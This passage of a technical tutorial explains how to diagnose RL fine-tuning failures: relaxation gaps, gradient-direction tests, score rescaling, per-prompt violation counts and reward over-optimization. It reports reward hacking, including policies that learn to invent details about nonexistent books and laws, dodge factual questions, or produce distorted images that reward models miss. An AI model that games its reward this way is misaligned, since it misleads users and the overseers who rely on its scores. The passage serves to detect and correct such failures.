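The signs of the two parts matter because the parts can cancel. If the scores were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.55, the total error would be zero, although each part would be 0.15 in size. A negative gap is plausible, since GRADE's soft version scored lower on mixtures than on real text.

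Both scores in the relaxation gap come from the same network, so they can be compared directly. A judge usually scores on a different scale, so its scores must be converted first. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) does this by standardizing every reward model's scores on the same set of texts, which the policies wrote before reinforcement learning.

A constant error is often harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that is wrong by the same amount everywhere still ranks all outputs correctly. It therefore helps to compare the latest checkpoint with the starting one, as in this continuation of the invented example:

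| | Start | Now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed score | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Discrete score | 0.45 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| Judge's score | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Relaxation gap | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Reward-model error | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |

The relaxation gap is now the larger error, but most of it was there before training began. The reward model's error has grown twice as much during training, so it deserves attention first. Wang, Du and colleagues summarize this kind of growth with a "capture index", which is one minus the ratio of the judge's gain to the reward model's gain. Here it is 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.40. They calculate it only when the reward model's score has risen by at least a quarter of a standard deviation, because the ratio is unstable for small gains.

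All three scores should use the same prompts, and the real text should be generated with the decoding settings that users will get. Havrylov and Titov found that always choosing the most probable symbol worked slightly but consistently better than random sampling, so changing the decoding rule between checkpoints could look like a change in the gap.

With a straight-through estimator, the relaxation gap is zero by construction, so this split won't reveal a wrong gradient.

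### Plot the discrete metric beside the loss

The easiest check is to plot the discrete metric during training. That metric is ranking accuracy for DPO, true NDCG for soft sorting, the violation rate for a safety rule, and the reward of generated text for soft tokens. The plot shows whether the surrogate is improving while its target is not, as when DPO's loss fell but few pairs changed order.

A rising reward and falling accuracy don't show whether a relaxation misled training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO, which involves no relaxation, and plotted its reward beside its true accuracy. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 examples, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. A developer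 using soft tokens could see the same two curves and blame the temperature. Plotting the discrete score from the training reward model as a third curve would settle whether the relaxation was responsible.

An easy pilot task can also give false reassurance. Yousefi and colleagues focused on CIFAR-10 because their logic-gate networks had only small relaxation gaps on simpler image sets such as MNIST.

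### Rescale the scores

To test for score inflation, a developer can shrink the latest scores to the spread they had at an early checkpoint and recompute the surrogate. Shrinking the scores doesn't change their order, so any improvement that disappears came from scale alone. In the earlier soft-sorting example, dividing the larger scores by ten removes the whole gain in smooth NDCG.

The early checkpoint can't be the first one if the method uses DPO-style scores, because those all start tied. Rescaling each list separately also reveals inflation that affects some prompts more than others. It won't reveal a single gap that has widened within a list, and it has no direct equivalent for soft tokens.

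### Repeat the run at several temperatures

A quick version of this test is to score one checkpoint's outputs at several values of τ. With Gumbel-softmax, the relaxed score must approach the discrete score as τ falls toward zero, so the useful result is how low τ must be before the two agree. If they agree only at a tenth of the training temperature, the reward model was scoring inputs quite unlike real text throughout the run.

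Retraining at each temperature τ takes far more compute, but it tests whether the relaxation changed the outcome. The comparison should use discrete scores and several random seeds. If the discrete score varies more across temperatures than across seeds, the relaxation is affecting the result. An error in the reward model would normally persist at every temperature.

Agreement between runs at different temperatures is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhu and colleagues observed that the bias of straight-through Gumbel-softmax generally remains as τ goes to zero, so every run could reach the same wrong answer. A small relaxation gap at each temperature doesn't rule out a problem either. In Yousefi and colleagues' temperature sweep, the gap was small throughout, but accuracy was clearly worse at τ = 2 than at τ = 1.

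A poor result at low τ also has two possible causes. The target itself may be worse, or the gradients may be too noisy, since lowering the temperature makes them noisier. Repeating the run with a larger batch helps to tell which.

### Test the direction of the gradient

When a straight-through run earns a disappointing reward, the gradient itself needs testing. The most informative reference is a policy gradient averaged over many samples while the model's weights are frozen. The developer calculates the cosine similarity between this average and the relaxed gradient, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

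A low similarity may only mean that the reference is noisy. To check, the developer can compute two policy gradients from separate, equally large sets of samples and compare them. If their similarity is c, each has a similarity of about √c with the true gradient. For example, if the two references have a similarity of 0.25 and the relaxed gradient has a similarity of 0.30 with each, its estimated similarity with the true gradient is 0.30/√0.25 = 0.60. Wang and Bui avoided this problem by calculating the exact gradient, but a language model has far too many possible responses for that.

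Havrylov and Titov used a cheaper perturbation test. Let u be the model's parameters, δ the direction of the gradient estimate and J the average score of discrete outputs. They moved the parameters a small distance ε along δ in both directions and calculated

[J(u + εδ) − J(u − εδ)] / 2ε ≈ δ · ∇J(u).

If J is a reward and the inner product of δ and the true gradient is positive, a small step along δ increases J. In the two-token example where straight-through estimators failed, δ is −0.25 and the true gradient is +0.25. Their product is −0.0625, so this test would catch an error that the score split misses.

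After the first 400 updates, Havrylov and Titov's estimated gradient was within 90 degrees of the true one more than 99% of the time. They cite a 1973 result by Polyak and Tsypkin that methods with this property converge under certain assumptions about the learning rate. But Havrylov and Titov's networks were small, and the figure doesn't cover the first 400 updates.

The test is lenient because an angle of 89 degrees passes. It also ignores the gradient's length, so it can't detect an error that upsets the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Havrylov and Titov suggest using the same Gumbel samples on both sides to reduce noise. The two scores then differ only if the step changes at least one token, so the difference is mostly zero when ε is very small. The test should also cover the reward term alone, since a correct KL gradient could hide a wrong reward gradient.

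A cruder test is to continue training from the suspect checkpoint with a policy gradient and the same reward model. If the discrete score rises well above its level at the end of relaxed training, the relaxation probably held it back. A flat score is harder to interpret because the policy gradient may just be slow to converge. In Havrylov and Titov's experiments, REINFORCE usually took five times as many updates to converge as the straight-through estimator, although it did better when messages were only one symbol long.

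### Count violations prompt by prompt

An average cost can meet its limit while safe responses offset harmful ones, so the next step is to count violations. The overall violation rate still doesn't show which prompts produce them. Suppose two models each break a rule in 5% of responses to 100 prompts. One breaks it 5% of the time on every prompt, while the other always breaks it on five prompts and never on the rest. With ten responses per prompt, the first model will break the rule at least once on about 40 prompts and the second on exactly five. The second model has a specific weakness that new training examples might correct.

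Small samples can miss frequent violations. If ten responses to a prompt contain no violations, the violation rate on that prompt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The count also depends on the accuracy of the classifier used to detect violations.

### Score the text with a second reward model

A second reward model can show whether the policy has exploited weaknesses specific to the first. It should score real text, because scoring mixtures would again combine both kinds of error.

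In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards separately. Training on a human-preference score raised that score but lowered measures of whether the picture matched the prompt. Training on an object detector raised those measures but lowered the preference score. In each case, the problem was visible in a second model's scores.

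But all the trained generators also produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs, which the rewards mostly missed. Hong and colleagues tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, where people had marked one image in each pair as having such defects. The models scored the clean image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, counting ties as half right, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward they built to detect these defects, using about 200 examples, reached 80%. People still need to look at some of the outputs even when two reward models agree.

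A judge from a different model family is safer, because Wang, Du and colleagues found that reward models scored outputs from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher. This advantage hardly changed with more optimization, so it affects comparisons between models more than it affects changes during one run.

### Reward over-optimization

Reward over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising a reward model's score after true quality has stopped improving. On a plot of training reward against quality, it looks like relaxation error, but it can occur without a relaxation.

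Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized against a proxy with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Both methods give the proxy ordinary text.

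The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- PPO: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-n quality peaks at d = 2.5, or about 6 nats, and returns to its starting value at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and the fitted formula then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

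Some shortfall is unavoidable. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, selecting for a high proxy score raises the noise as much as the true reward. The capture index would be 0.5, but the true reward would still rise. A falling gold score therefore means that the proxy's errors are worse than independent noise.

The same pattern occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' PPO formula also describes how win rates change with KL divergence in DPO-style training. If a DPO model's win rate falls while its loss improves, the logistic loss isn't necessarily the cause.

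The same pattern appears in newer language models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, using an AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge could shift its scores but couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could do this. Scoring answers on a random subset of the criteria at each step reduced the later decline.

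Quality can also level off instead of falling. In Wang, Du and colleagues' experiments with small Qwen and Llama models, 41% to 66% of the final gain in training reward did not appear in independent reward models' scores, but quality hardly dropped from its peak. Policies trained on a Qwen reward model still learned to invent details about nonexistent books, laws and companies, and did so in 97% to 100% of tests. Training on a Llama reward model produced policies that more often avoided answering ordinary factual questions.

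More preference data delays over-optimization, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The comparisons all used responses from the starting policy, so the result doesn't cover labeling new responses from the policy during training.

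### Over-optimization in image models

Image diffusion models are a useful control. They usually generate pictures by removing noise from continuous values, so they have no tokens to relax, and developers can backpropagate a reward directly.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, found that two such methods, ReFL and DRaFT, raised an aesthetic score while the pictures matched their prompts less well and became less varied. In a further test, all the methods had a KL penalty and a limited number of queries to the aesthetic scorer:

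| Method | Aesthetic score (optimized) | Match to prompt (ImageReward) | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, direct reward gradients | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF, their own method | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

The aesthetic score rose on finished pictures, so SEIKO's failure came from the reward. PPO, which doesn't use reward gradients, also scored badly on prompt matching. SQDF applies reward gradients to one denoising step at a time and gives early steps less weight. A method can therefore use reward gradients and a KL penalty and still get good results, though the penalty alone didn't ensure them.

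Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, report that a KL penalty mainly changes how long the problem takes to appear. They trained image models with PPO, and runs with and without the penalty had similar defects once they reached similar rewards. Adding a second reward delayed the defects but didn't prevent them in long runs. They judged this by looking at the images, but the KL result agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early.

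The exact solution of the penalized objective helps explain this. *GARDO* (2025) notes that if the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, the one with the higher reward model score is more probable under the optimal policy. If the worse output scores higher by 1, it is about 22,000 times as probable as the better one at β = 0.1 and 2.7 times as probable at β = 1. A stronger penalty (a larger β) brings the two probabilities closer together, but the worse output always remains more probable.

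### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The relaxed score rises, but the same reward model's score for real text doesn't | Relaxation error | Lower τ, or use real tokens in the forward pass |
| Both of those scores rise, but an independent judge's doesn't | Reward over-optimization | Stop earlier, then retrain the reward model with labels on current outputs |
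| DPO's loss falls, but few pairs change order | The loss measures improvement over the reference model | Check win rate first; if order matters, try a smaller β or a better reference model |
| Smooth NDCG rises, but the gain disappears after rescaling | Score inflation | Choose checkpoints by true NDCG and win rate |
| A straight-through run stalls or loses reward, and the perturbation test is negative | Gradient bias | Switch to a policy gradient or REBAR |
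| Low-τ runs vary widely and improve with larger batches | Gradient variance | Keep the larger batch or raise τ |
| The average cost meets its limit, but some prompts often produce violations | Safe responses offset harmful ones | Penalize each response's violation and add training examples for those prompts |
| Two reward models approve, but people object | A shared blind spot | Collect human labels for that defect and train a reward on them |
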